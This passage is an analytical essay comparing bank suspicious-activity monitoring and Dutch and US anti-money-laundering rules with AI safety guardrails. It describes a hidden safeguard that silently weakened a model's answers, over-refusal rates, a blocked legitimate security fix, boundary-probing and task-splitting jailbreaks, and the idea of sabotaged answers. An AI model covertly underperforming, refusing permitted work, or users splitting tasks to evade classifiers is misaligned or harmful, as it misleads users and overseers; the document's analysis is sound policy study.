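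Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) suggests that some banks had been telling customers less than the law allowed. Compliance officers had good reason to be cautious, because revealing a SAR could bring sanctions and saying too little seldom did. The same incentive leads banks to file SARs defensively. Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* suggests that the statement may change this incentive. Banks still have no duty to explain why they closed an account, and they get no safe harbour if they reveal too much. But they can no longer blame SAR secrecy when an examiner or a customer's lawyer asks why they stayed silent.

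The regulators also tied the statement to a 2025 executive order against "politicized debanking". New rules already bar three of the regulators from pressing banks to drop customers over political or religious views, or solely for working in a lawful but politically disfavoured business. These rules would not protect Rosa if her bank dropped her over the cost of her alerts.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

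Anthropic briefly tried something closer to SAR secrecy. When Fable 5 launched in June, users saw a notice whenever a question about cybersecurity or biology went to a less capable model. They saw no notice when a different safeguard acted on requests about building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or systems for training a model across many machines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 attributes this to a fear of speeding up other developers whose models might lack adequate safeguards.

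Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, but less well. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, which listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it wrote the answer, or using a version with a small amount of extra training.

Anthropic had disclosed in a 319-page document that the safeguard existed, but it did not tell users when the safeguard affected them. SARs are similar in that anyone can know banks file them, but customers aren't told about their own. Unlike the safeguard, though, a SAR doesn't change the customer's service, so a closer equivalent would be a bank that suspected Rosa and quietly paid her less interest.

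Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics objected within hours, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Interconnects accepted that the company was entitled to use visible fallbacks, but called a model that gets less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the border between frontier development and other AI research, including much safety research, is blurry. A classifier would therefore catch some of the wrong people without their knowing it.

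Within two days Anthropic apologised and announced a visible fallback instead. According to its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, whereas a hidden one can be "targeted more narrowly" and cause very few false positives. Anthropic had chosen the hidden kind to launch quickly, and now called that "the wrong tradeoff". In the rest of the announcement, copied by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while it improved its classifiers.

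A visible safeguard needs a wider safety margin because more attackers will disguise their requests. Suppose again that dangerous requests score at least 0.60 and that a disguise lowers scores by 0.20. Attackers who don't know that a safeguard is acting have little reason to disguise anything, so a threshold of 0.55 is low enough. Once they can see each block, they will look for the disguise, and the threshold has to drop to 0.40. If 3,000 harmless requests a day score above 0.55 and 30,000 score above 0.40, telling users when they are blocked leads to ten times as many false alarms.

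The narrower safeguard can still do more harm. If each visible fallback wastes two minutes, users lose 1,000 hours a day to the 30,000 false alarms. They lose as much to the 3,000 hidden ones if each wastes 20 minutes. A researcher who builds on a subtly weakened answer could easily lose a day looking for the fault.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard weakened the answers to roughly 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users and sent 1%, the share was about 3%. Everyone else had to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. One developer who replied to the announcement wrote that silent model swaps had made it impossible to benchmark their own workflows. Because the safeguard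 was hidden, Anthropic also couldn't use complaints to check its claim of few false positives.

### Notices, feedback and charges

A Fable user now sees a label showing which model wrote the answer, in addition to the notice of a fallback. The conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. Even then, the original request remains in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic advises users to edit it before retrying. Users can also report mistaken blocks, and the company says these reports help it narrow the safeguards.

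Businesses that connect their own software to Claude get more detail. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each refusal normally comes with one of five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for everything else. Rosa's bank may now tell her roughly as much, but it can also choose to tell her nothing.

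When Anthropic's system refuses a request before producing any output, Anthropic charges for it if the refusal concerns biology, frontier development or reasoning extraction, but not if it concerns cybersecurity or general harms. It says it chose to charge in the categories with few false positives. Biology may be one of them partly because Anthropic doesn't count blocking a virologist's dual-use question as a mistake, even if the virologist is honest.

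The charge is a weak deterrent to coordinated attacks, at least for short questions. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word). A 400-token question costs 0.4 cents, so an attacker could send 10,000 of them for $40. Refused requests also count towards the customer's request limit, which probably slows attackers more than the charge does, at least until they open more accounts.

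Takáts proposed charging banks a fee for each report they file, but Anthropic charges the user it flags. Its charge therefore doesn't discourage false alarms, and the company even earns a little money from each one. Refunding users whose complaints turn out to be justified would stop it from earning money from those errors, without helping attackers much.

### How many harmless requests do models refuse?

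Developers measure over-refusal by sending a model acceptable requests on sensitive subjects and counting how many it declines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports such a test across 16 policy areas and seven languages, alongside a matching test with harmful requests. The company tested each model both on its own and on Claude.ai, where it is given standing instructions on how to behave.

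| Model | Harmless requests refused, on its own | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, on its own | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |

The standing instructions act much like a lower threshold. They stop Fable 5.1 from mishandling 486 of every 10,000 harmful requests and make it refuse 34 of every 10,000 harmless ones. Few banks could get as good a tradeoff by moving a threshold.

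But these rates don't show how often Fable's users are blocked, because Anthropic ran the tests without the safety classifiers it uses in production. The totals also pool all seven languages, so the table wouldn't show whether a model refused Hindi speakers far more often than English speakers.

Most of what Anthropic has published about the classifiers themselves describes improvements. At launch, Fable 5's broad biology block caught people who wanted help with a lab result or biology homework. Anthropic says its August update spares many of them, and doctors and nurses can now get more help with clinical tasks. Researchers in virology, toxicology and drug design still get a less capable model unless they join a programme for vetted scientists.

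In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells programmers to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Elsewhere the announcement describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but interventions also include correct blocks. Some of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search source code for security flaws, which the earlier safeguards were meant to block. The percentage also doesn't show how common blocks were, since they could have fallen from 10 sessions in 100 to 4, or from 1 to 0.4.

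One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to what users experience because it uses real sessions instead of invented questions. The company took cybersecurity sessions from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many of these each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. However, the test relies on the language model's classification to determine which users are innocent.

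### Does telling users help attackers?

A chatbot user can find a guardrail's boundary much faster than a bank customer can find an alert threshold. An attacker could make a request slightly more or less explicit and see whether the classifier blocks it. If each attempt halves the range where the boundary could lie, ten attempts locate it to within about a thousandth of the original range, in perhaps five minutes. Real requests vary in more than one way, so the search takes longer, but the attacker still learns something from every block.

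Keeping flags secret removes only part of this advantage for attackers. No developer can hide a refusal, and an attacker can detect a hidden downgrade by running the code the model wrote or putting the same question to a rival model. Secrecy does make each attempt slower and its result less certain. Patient attackers will eventually get past that, but ordinary users stay misled because they don't think to test their answers.

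Anthropic already tests its safeguards assuming that attackers can tell when they are blocked. In one test, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic concedes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

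Human testers have found an evasion that closely resembles splitting deposits. Trajectory Labs, a firm hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for known software flaws. In ten sessions, its testers broke the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and never told Fable 5.1 what the pieces were for. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the crucial steps. Hiding the notices would have made little difference, because Anthropic's policy allows each piece.

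Notices can even help the developer, as the teller's remark helped Marta's bank, because a user's reaction can reveal their intent. Tom might reword his question once or twice, as Anthropic itself advises, and then give up. Someone who sends sixty versions, each hiding the purpose better than the last, is trying to get around the guardrail.

The case for SAR secrecy also applies to logging, account reviews and referrals to the police, because these don't change the user's service and a warning could ruin an investigation. A block or a downgrade is more like a rejected deposit or a closed account. Banks may explain those decisions, and in Morrison Foerster's reading, US regulators want them to do so more often. So a developer should tell users when it has changed what they receive, and roughly why. It can keep the score and the wording that triggered the flag secret, and it should expect some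 extra false alarms as a result of giving notice.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for this rule. A terrorist who is refused will look elsewhere, but one who is given a quietly sabotaged protocol might waste months on it. That would be a strong argument for deception if the classifier were nearly always right. But if only one flagged request in a hundred came from a terrorist, the developer would also give false laboratory instructions to 99 honest people, some of whom might be handling dangerous microbes.

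## Did the risk-based approach cut needless alerts?

A bank could leave customers like Rosa alone more often if it spent less effort on low-risk customers and more on high-risk ones. Regulators call this the risk-based approach, and they have promoted it for more than twenty years. There is little evidence that it has cut needless work. In the United States, banks kept filing more reports. In the Netherlands, reports fell at first, but after prosecutors and the central bank cracked down, the number that banks filed rose more than twentyfold in seven years.

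These figures are for reports, not alerts. People outside a bank don't normally see the alerts its analysts close, so reports are the closest thing to a public measure of alerts.

### From fixed limits to judgement

The first laws against money laundering mostly set fixed limits, such as a sum of cash above which a bank had to file a report. According to *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009), governments liked these limits because banks knew exactly what to report and inspectors could easily check that they had. But governments stopped relying on the limits alone because launderers could stay just under them and banks had to report many payments that nobody thought suspicious.

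Governments then gave banks more discretion. The United States added the suspicious activity report in 1996 but kept the cash report, and the Netherlands made a similar change in 2005. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes the international standards, now tells governments to match their measures to the risks they find.

Unger and van Waarden explain the risk-based approach with the example of a pedestrian crossing. Under a fixed rule, police punish anyone who crosses on red. Under a risk-based rule, the red light is only a warning, and pedestrians decide whether it is safe to cross. The police watch the dangerous places, such as blind bends or the street outside a pub at closing time. Likewise, under risk-based banking rules, the bank judges its customers and the examiner judges the bank.

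The comparison leaves out the difference in incentives between pedestrians and banks. Pedestrians have good reason to judge traffic well because they get hit if they misjudge it. A bank suffers mainly if an examiner later disagrees with its judgement, so it has a reason to make whichever decision will be easiest to defend.

### The early Dutch success

Unger and van Waarden found that the risk-based approach had opposite effects on reporting in the United States and the Netherlands. American banks and similar institutions filed 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. Dutch reports, leaving out money transfers, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Dutch banks' reporting costs fell by about 20%, and the government agency that receives the reports judged 48% of the banks' reports suspicious. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in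 2007.

Their main explanation is that Dutch banks had little to fear. The highest fine for failing to report was €150,000, and hardly anyone had to pay one. In the United States, ABN AMRO alone had paid $80 million. Dutch officials also preferred advice to punishment and wrote the 2005 reporting criteria together with the industry. This fits Takáts's model, in which lower fines lead to fewer and better reports.

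The case is weaker than it looks, however. The 2005 reform also raised the fixed limit for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have cut reports even if nobody had used discretion. Convictions might have risen anyway, because laundering had become a separate offence only in 2001 and prosecutors were still learning to use the new law. A low number of reports can also mean that a bank isn't looking for laundering. Prosecutors later found that ING had capped its alerts between 2010 and 2016, when it still had little reason to fear a fine.

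### What happened when the penalties grew

ING paid a €675 million fine in 2018, 4,500 times the old maximum for failing to report. ABN AMRO settled in 2021, and the central bank put many other banks through long programmes to correct their failings. The law still left reporting to the banks' judgement, so the Netherlands became a rough test of how larger penalties affect a risk-based system.

The table combines Unger and van Waarden's figures for 2007 with later ones in *From recovery to balance*, a 2022 report by De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank.

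| Year | Reports from banks | Judged suspicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5,900 | 2,848 | 48% |
| 2017 | 22,789 | 4,163 | 18% |
| 2019 | 147,952 | 12,919 | 9% |
| 2021 | 262,991 | 47,325 | 18% |

By 2024 the Dutch banks were filing more than 530,000 reports a year, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026). So the Dutch exception disappeared once Dutch penalties came to resemble American ones. The banks' behaviour changed within a few years, although Unger and van Waarden had expected a country's legal culture to be hard to change.

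Reports rose almost twelvefold between 2017 and 2021, yet the last column shows that the share judged suspicious was the same at the end as at the start. That is harder to reconcile with the idea that frightened banks merely file needless reports, because the share would have fallen to about 2% if the extra reports had been worthless. Many of the extra reports probably described activity that banks had been missing, as one would expect after ING's caps.

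But "suspicious" is a loose measure of a report's quality. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), about half of the transactions the agency declared suspicious in 2025 involved people whom investigators already had on file. If a bank reports such a person for a poor reason, the transaction is still declared suspicious. The number declared suspicious also depends on how many cases the agency has time to study.

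Across all types of business, the share of reported transactions judged suspicious fell from 14% in 2020 to 3% in 2024. We can infer little about banks from that drop, because payment companies and cryptocurrency firms filed most of the extra reports. For 90% of the transactions that payment companies reported in 2025, the only link to the Netherlands was that the money passed through a Dutch firm.

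The totals also change for reasons unrelated to crime. Credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023, more than 420,000 in 2024 and about 191,000 in 2025, because the central bank had told them to report every kind of fraud, including old cases. If a criminal cheats someone through 100 payments, one bank files a single report and another files 100. The totals are therefore a poor measure of whether the system has become more cautious, since they mostly reflect reporting practices.

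### Does judgement produce better reports?

Reports based on judgement seem better than reports based on fixed limits. Dutch businesses still file both kinds. In 2025, FIU-the Netherlands received just over 3 million reports. Fixed limits produced 60% of them, but only about 13% of the transactions it declared suspicious. That works out at roughly 1 suspicious transaction for every 150 reports triggered by a limit, and 1 for every 15 reports that someone filed because a payment looked wrong.

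Some of this tenfold gap arises because the agency's analysts search for reports on particular subjects, and a report that explains a suspicion is easier to find than one that gives only a sum and a date. The limit-based reports can also help during an investigation, for instance by showing that a suspect bought something expensive. Still, designers who want good leads should prefer reports that explain the suspicion.

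Judgement helps only if the bank exercises it. For its full report, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), the audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) scored 647 reports from five of the larger banks on a scale from 1 to 6. One criterion was whether the bank had explained why it looked into the customer. Three banks averaged 4.8 or 4.9, and the worst averaged 2.7.

The auditors also found that banks sometimes filed many reports in one day. At one big bank, the reports from such a peak were much worse than its others, mainly because staff had pasted in standard text with no details. There are signs that these peaks came from deadlines the bank had agreed with the central bank, such as finishing a task by the end of a quarter. When a regulator sets a deadline for clearing cases, staff can easily end up clearing them without considering them properly.

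### Why discretion made banks more cautious

In its 2022 report, the Dutch central bank asked banks to use simpler checks where the risk was low and said that fear of making mistakes must not dominate the fight against financial crime. But the auditors looked at 31 of its examinations and assessments from 2020 to 2024 and found only one that mentioned unnecessary checks. In 2025, after the period the audit covered, the central bank studied whether banks' checks were proportionate.

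The central bank acknowledged to the auditors and in internal documents that its own strictness may have contributed to excessive checks. It also blamed the settlements and fines for making banks avoid risk, and the law's open wording for leaving too much room for interpretation.

That open wording makes it hard for a regulator to help. Banks may treat the central bank's example of good practice as compulsory, even where it doesn't suit their customers, but without an example they don't know what will satisfy an examiner, so they do more than they need to. Guidance on what a bank may leave out, such as FinCEN's 2025 answers on filing, avoids some of this because a bank that copies it does less work.

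The extra checks didn't always follow the risk either. Bars, restaurants and hotels are a high-risk sector for laundering, but most owners the auditors asked said the checks caused them no great trouble. Mosques had to explain transactions that involved neither cash nor foreign transfers, while the Catholic and Protestant churches in the study didn't have to. The auditors saw this as a sign of discrimination. In their sample of bank reports, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, far above the population's share of people with a migration background. They couldn't explain the difference, and it could have causes other than prejudice. For example, migrant workers may be exploited more often and so appear in reports as victims.

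The auditors think treating groups differently could be justified if the system demonstrably worked and followed real risks. Nobody has shown that it works, so its results cannot justify the difference in treatment.

Dutch banks have to report "unusual" transactions, a lower threshold than the "suspicious" ones that banks report in most of the EU. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026), new EU rules will raise the Dutch threshold to "suspicious" in 2027. The lower threshold was meant to let banks do less research and leave the sorting to the government. That could work like the two-stage classifier described earlier, but the second stage is far too small. In 2024, eight banks had about 13,000 full-time staff working against money laundering, while the agency that receives their reports had 64. The agency doesn't record which reports someone has looked at.

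### The American proposals of 2026

American regulators want to limit how far an examiner can second-guess a bank. Congress changed the law in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, but regulators have spent years turning it into rules for banks' programmes. FinCEN proposed one version in July 2024, then withdrew it and proposed another in April 2026, together with three of the federal banking regulators. The Federal Reserve followed with its own version on July 7.

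FinCEN's April proposal would separate how a bank designs its programme from how it runs it. Once a bank has properly established a programme, regulators could take certain kinds of action only over the most serious failures in running it. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the Federal Reserve's version would focus supervision on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Banks could move staff and money from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. FinCEN also wants to stop examiners and auditors from replacing a bank's reasonable judgement with their own.

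The proposals might change things for Rosa. Suppose her bank studies cash-heavy salons that have had steady deposits for at least five years and finds almost no reportable activity. It raises their alert threshold from three deposits in 15 days to eight, writes down its reasons, and keeps sampling activity below the new threshold. Two years later, one of these salons turns out to be laundering drug money. Today the bank might worry that an examiner would blame the change. Under the proposals, one such miss should count as isolated, and Rosa would no longer set off alerts just by running her business.

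U.S. Bank's hidden caps and TD Bank's unmonitored transfers should get no such protection, because both failures were systemic.

FinCEN's other main change would require banking regulators to consult the agency before taking certain actions. This could matter a good deal, because FinCEN has more reason than an examiner to care about useless reports. It runs the database where the reports end up and hears from the investigators who use it, while an examiner who pushes a bank to file more reports doesn't have to read them.

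In Takáts's model, a protected space could cut needless reports, but too much protection could stop reporting altogether. In the simple example, the bank reported everything if the fine exceeded $89,200 and nothing if it was below $1,200. Suppose the fine is $200,000, so the bank reports everything. If a good written record protected the bank in 60% of cases, the average fine would be $80,000, and the bank would report only the payments with a high signal. If the record protected it in 99.5% of cases, the average fine would be $1,000, and the bank would report nothing.

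The instruction that auditors respect the bank's judgement is the riskiest part. At TD Bank, auditors were among those who pointed out that scenario reviews were overdue. Under this instruction, an auditor could still report a missed deadline, but might hesitate to say that ignoring most electronic transfers was unreasonable.

The proposals may also do less than banks hope, because the limits FinCEN describes apply to banking regulators. Prosecutors brought the cases against ING and ABN AMRO, and the $40 million forfeiture that worried bankers in Fox's day also went to federal prosecutors. Large penalties also continue. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a securities broker. Other bankers may notice only the amount, although Morrison Foerster note that the fine was for wilful violations by a repeat offender, the kind of case the proposals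 leave open to punishment.

Comments on the April proposal closed on June 9. Morrison Foerster's October review of the previous quarter's regulatory changes lists no final rule.

### How much criminal money does any of this stop?

Authorities confiscate very little criminal money. Dutch prosecutors confiscated €291 million in 2021, which is 1.8% of the estimated €16 billion in criminal money that De Nederlandsche Bank says is earned in the country each year. For the world as a whole, the bank cites an estimate of 0.05% from R. Pol's 2020 article on whether anti-money-laundering is "the world's least effective policy experiment".

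Dutch banks spent nearly €1.4 billion on anti-money-laundering work in 2021, or almost €5 for every euro confiscated. The eight banks in the audit put their costs at about €1.6 billion in 2024. Around one in five Dutch bank employees now does this work, according to DutchNews.nl's *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026). The big banks expect to cut about 2,600 of these jobs as AI takes over routine tasks.

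Confiscation is a harsh test because the system is also supposed to keep criminals out of banks. The central bank cites research that supports the system. Gerbrands and colleagues (2022) found that a 2015 European directive hindered laundering networks, and Chong and Lopez-de-Silanes (2015), who compared nearly 100 countries, found less laundering where the rules were stronger. But comparisons between countries can mislead, since a country with strong banking rules probably also has better police and courts. Laundering is also hard to measure in any country.

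The Dutch auditors concluded that nobody can really prove that money laundering has been prevented. If a bank seldom drops a criminal customer, it may be screening new customers very well, or it may not be looking for criminals. The auditors found no overall evaluation of what the Dutch system achieves, even though ministers had announced plans to improve it in 2019, 2022 and 2025.

This limits what AI developers can learn from banks. Decades of banking provide good evidence about how people behave when punished for misses, but much weaker evidence that monitoring prevents harm. Guardrails have one advantage over bank reports, because a blocked request goes unanswered. But a developer can't tell how many attacks it prevented by counting blocks, just as a Dutch bank can't tell how much money laundering it prevented by counting reports.

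### Verified users

AI developers already take a risk-based approach. They set stricter thresholds for biology and cybersecurity than for other subjects, and relax them for professionals who can prove their identity, as Anthropic does through programmes for security workers and life scientists.

The cost rule supports verifying users. At the earlier ratio of 10,000 to 1, a developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests for exploit code is harmful when anyone can ask, but only 1 in 100,000 when the developer has checked the person's identity and job. The developer should then block the request from a stranger and answer the same request from a verified user. Better analysis of the wording could not separate the two cases, because the wording is identical. Verification gives the developer something like the customer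 file that Marta's analyst had.

It can also burden legitimate users, as a software engineer explained in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). The engineer asked Claude to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. Claude found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped it. To get an exemption through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any arrangement that stops Anthropic from keeping the company's data, and Anthropic could still have refused. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, which confirmed the flaw and helped to fix it.

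The furious blog post shows who is likely to be left out, though one post can't show how many people feel this way or how many applicants Anthropic approves. A firm that tests networks for a living can wait a few days once and then work freely for months. Tom needs an exploit for one old server, so he would probably give up or use another model. His hospital may also be unable to let an outside company keep its data.

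The condition on data is justified. Verified users get the most dangerous answers, so a developer most needs to be able to review their past traffic for misuse. Without logs, the developer would have to rely on the identity check for as long as the account existed.

Attackers will also want verified accounts. If criminals stole or faked enough of them that 1 in 5,000 requests from verified users was harmful, the risk would again exceed the threshold, and the developer should then block the people it had promised to trust. The verification check can also go wrong as the Dutch checks did. A reviewer who trusts a famous university more than an independent researcher, or one country's passport more than another's, may be responding to a real difference in risk or only following habit. A developer could find out which by comparing refusals with later misuse across these groups, which Dutch banks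 and regulators never did.

### Would a protected space suit AI developers?

A developer that relaxes a threshold today takes the same kind of risk as a bank. If it answers thousands more security questions and one answer leads to an attack, critics will find the decision and ask who approved it. A protected space would let the developer record beforehand its chosen threshold, how many harmful requests it expected to miss and how many harmless ones it would stop blocking. A regulator would then not punish it for misses within a reasonable plan.

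In one respect this would work better for AI than for banks, because a regulator could check a developer's logs to see whether a miss was honest. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days should therefore get less protection, unless it keeps enough of a record to support its case.

If a developer's below-the-line tests turn out as badly as U.S. Bank's did, showing that its plan was wrong, it should have to change the threshold or lose its protection. It should also have to publish its false alarms along with its misses. Otherwise, the written plan could become another standard text that staff paste in before a deadline.

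The American distinction between isolated and systemic failures doesn't suit every kind of harm. Missing one salon is a small mistake for a bank, but a developer that misses one request for help with a biological weapon may have made a huge one, even if its classifier caught the other 999. So the protected space should be widest where a single miss does limited damage, such as requests to find flaws that ordinary security tools already find, and very narrow for biological weapons.

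A regulator's promise also wouldn't stop lawsuits like the one British Columbia brought against OpenAI. Unger and van Waarden predicted that a risk-based system might not last in a country with aggressive courts, because judges would decide case by case what a careful bank should have done, and their decisions would add up to a new set of fixed rules. Courts could create such rules for AI developers faster than they did for banks, since people are already suing developers and few laws define a reasonable threshold. Unless legislators made a documented decision count in court too, a cautious company would still set its thresholds based on what a jury might accept.

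## Which model validation rules fit AI guardrails?

A documented plan deserves protection only if someone has checked that the guardrail does what the plan says. Banks call this check model validation. People who didn't build the system examine whether it is sound and keeps working as intended. US regulators gave banks detailed instructions for this in 2011, then replaced them in April 2026 with looser ones that leave out generative AI. Neither version applies to AI developers, but the older one covers most of what a developer should check, including a step that could have exposed an 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon safeguards.

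### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote the 2011 guidance, which bankers usually call SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter number. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, validation had three core parts, and the regulators also wanted "effective challenge" throughout.

- *Conceptual soundness* means that the design and its assumptions make sense. A validator at Marta's bank might ask why the rule counts three deposits in 15 days, and whether she could avoid it by opening a second account.
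- *Outcomes analysis* compares what the model predicted with what happened. If the bank expected 200,000 alerts a year and got 400,000, someone has to find out why.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks that the model still works after launch, for example when customers start paying by phone instead of in cash.
- *Effective challenge* is criticism from people who can spot a model's flaws and get them fixed. The regulators wrote that it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

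TD Bank's auditors were competent enough to notice that scenario reviews were overdue, but lacked the influence to get them done. The 2011 guidance also suggested tying validators' pay to how good and how critical their reviews were, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A validator whose bonus depends on meeting the launch date will probably find fewer problems.

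The guidance defined a model so broadly that banks couldn't easily tell which of their monitors counted as models. In 2021 the regulators issued a statement on anti-money-laundering systems that left the decision to each bank but gave some examples. Simple tools that flag transactions on a single factor were not models, nor were systems that add up cash for currency transaction reports. So the software that checks whether Marta has deposited more than $10,000 in a day needed no model validation, but a program that estimates how unusual her deposits are for a nail salon probably needed it.

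### When validation delays a fix

A launderer can change methods while a bank is still validating its new scenario. According to Orrick, the 2021 statement clarified that banks had some flexibility to make rapid updates. But industry feedback and the OCC's own comments suggest that the guidance remained more rigid in practice than regulators had intended, especially at small community banks. Under the 2011 text, banks were supposed to review or validate each model "at least annually". In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that this did not oblige them to validate their models every year.

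AI developers face the same delay when somebody discovers a jailbreak. Suppose attackers use it ten times a day, and a retrained classifier would stop nine of those attacks. If validation takes three weeks, 189 attacks that the new classifier would have stopped get through. Releasing the classifier immediately could also do harm if it blocks an extra 2,000 harmless requests a day, or 42,000 over the three weeks. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, waiting does 4.5 times as much harm as releasing the classifier immediately.

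When a developer loosens a guardrail too far, harmful requests get through and the developer can't take back the answers. A sensible rule would therefore let a developer tighten a threshold first and validate the change within a few weeks, but require validation before any loosening. Without the deadline, an emergency threshold could easily become permanent, since few people outside the company would notice the extra false alarms.

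### What the 2026 replacement leaves out

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew both the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement. Their replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13, keeps the three parts of validation but describes them briefly. It has no annual schedule and drops the detailed discussion of how to verify a model's code and study cases where staff overrode the model.

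According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and promise not to criticise any bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

The new definition covers only "complex" methods and excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Marta's bank could probably leave out its three-deposit rule. The $48,000 monthly cash threshold is harder to classify, because the rule is simple but the bank took the number from statistics on 4 million monthly totals.

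Excluding simple rules from model validation looks unwise given how banks have failed. TD Bank's Zelle scenario was very simple, yet it could almost never produce an alert. Comparing its threshold with Zelle's own limit would have quickly revealed the problem. Banks must still test such rules under other requirements, such as New York's Part 504, but the main federal guidance on validation no longer covers them.

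Generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, are also outside the guidance because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance might therefore cover only part of a guardrail. Suppose a bank used the system that Cunningham and colleagues built. Its linear probe might count as a model because it is a statistical formula, but the second stage, a classifier built from the generative model Claude Haiku 4.5, might not. The bank could then validate the probe thoroughly and ignore the classifier, which supplies the other half of the score used to decide whether to refuse a request.

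Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks must still manage excluded systems under their general risk controls. Regulators have been slow to give more specific advice. In April they promised to ask "in the near future" for information on how banks use AI (OCC, 2026), but no such request seems to have appeared by early December.

Examiners did not wait for it and by June had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, an umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' hands-off approach to agentic AI (Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

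On November 4 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", following a recent executive order that uses the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks.

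The framework offers a better way than the April guidance to decide which systems need the most checking. It suggests that examiners consider what could go wrong rather than how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a crude keyword filter that can ban users needs more validation than an advanced classifier that only writes to a log.

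### Is the guardrail's design sound?

A safety classifier's design includes a written list of what it should block, its training examples, and assumptions about attackers. Anthropic says that when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it rewrote the list to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. It then created new training data and retrained the classifier. This process is reasonable, but Anthropic's announcement includes neither the list nor the experts' comments, so readers can't judge whether the new boundary is in the right place.

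A validator should also challenge the assumptions. In assessing bioweapon risk, Anthropic reasons that someone would need repeated help over weeks, not a handful of answers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Another blogger, thezvi, objects that a group might be stuck on one step, so a single answer could make a big difference.

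A guardrail with the same recall could give excellent protection against an attacker who needs many harmful answers and poor protection against one who needs a single answer. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning it blocks 90% of harmful requests, and an attacker keeps retrying with the same chance of success each time. Someone who needs 50 answers will trigger about 450 blocks, which gives the developer plenty of time to notice. Someone who needs one answer has a 65% chance of getting it within ten tries.

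### Do the results match the predictions?

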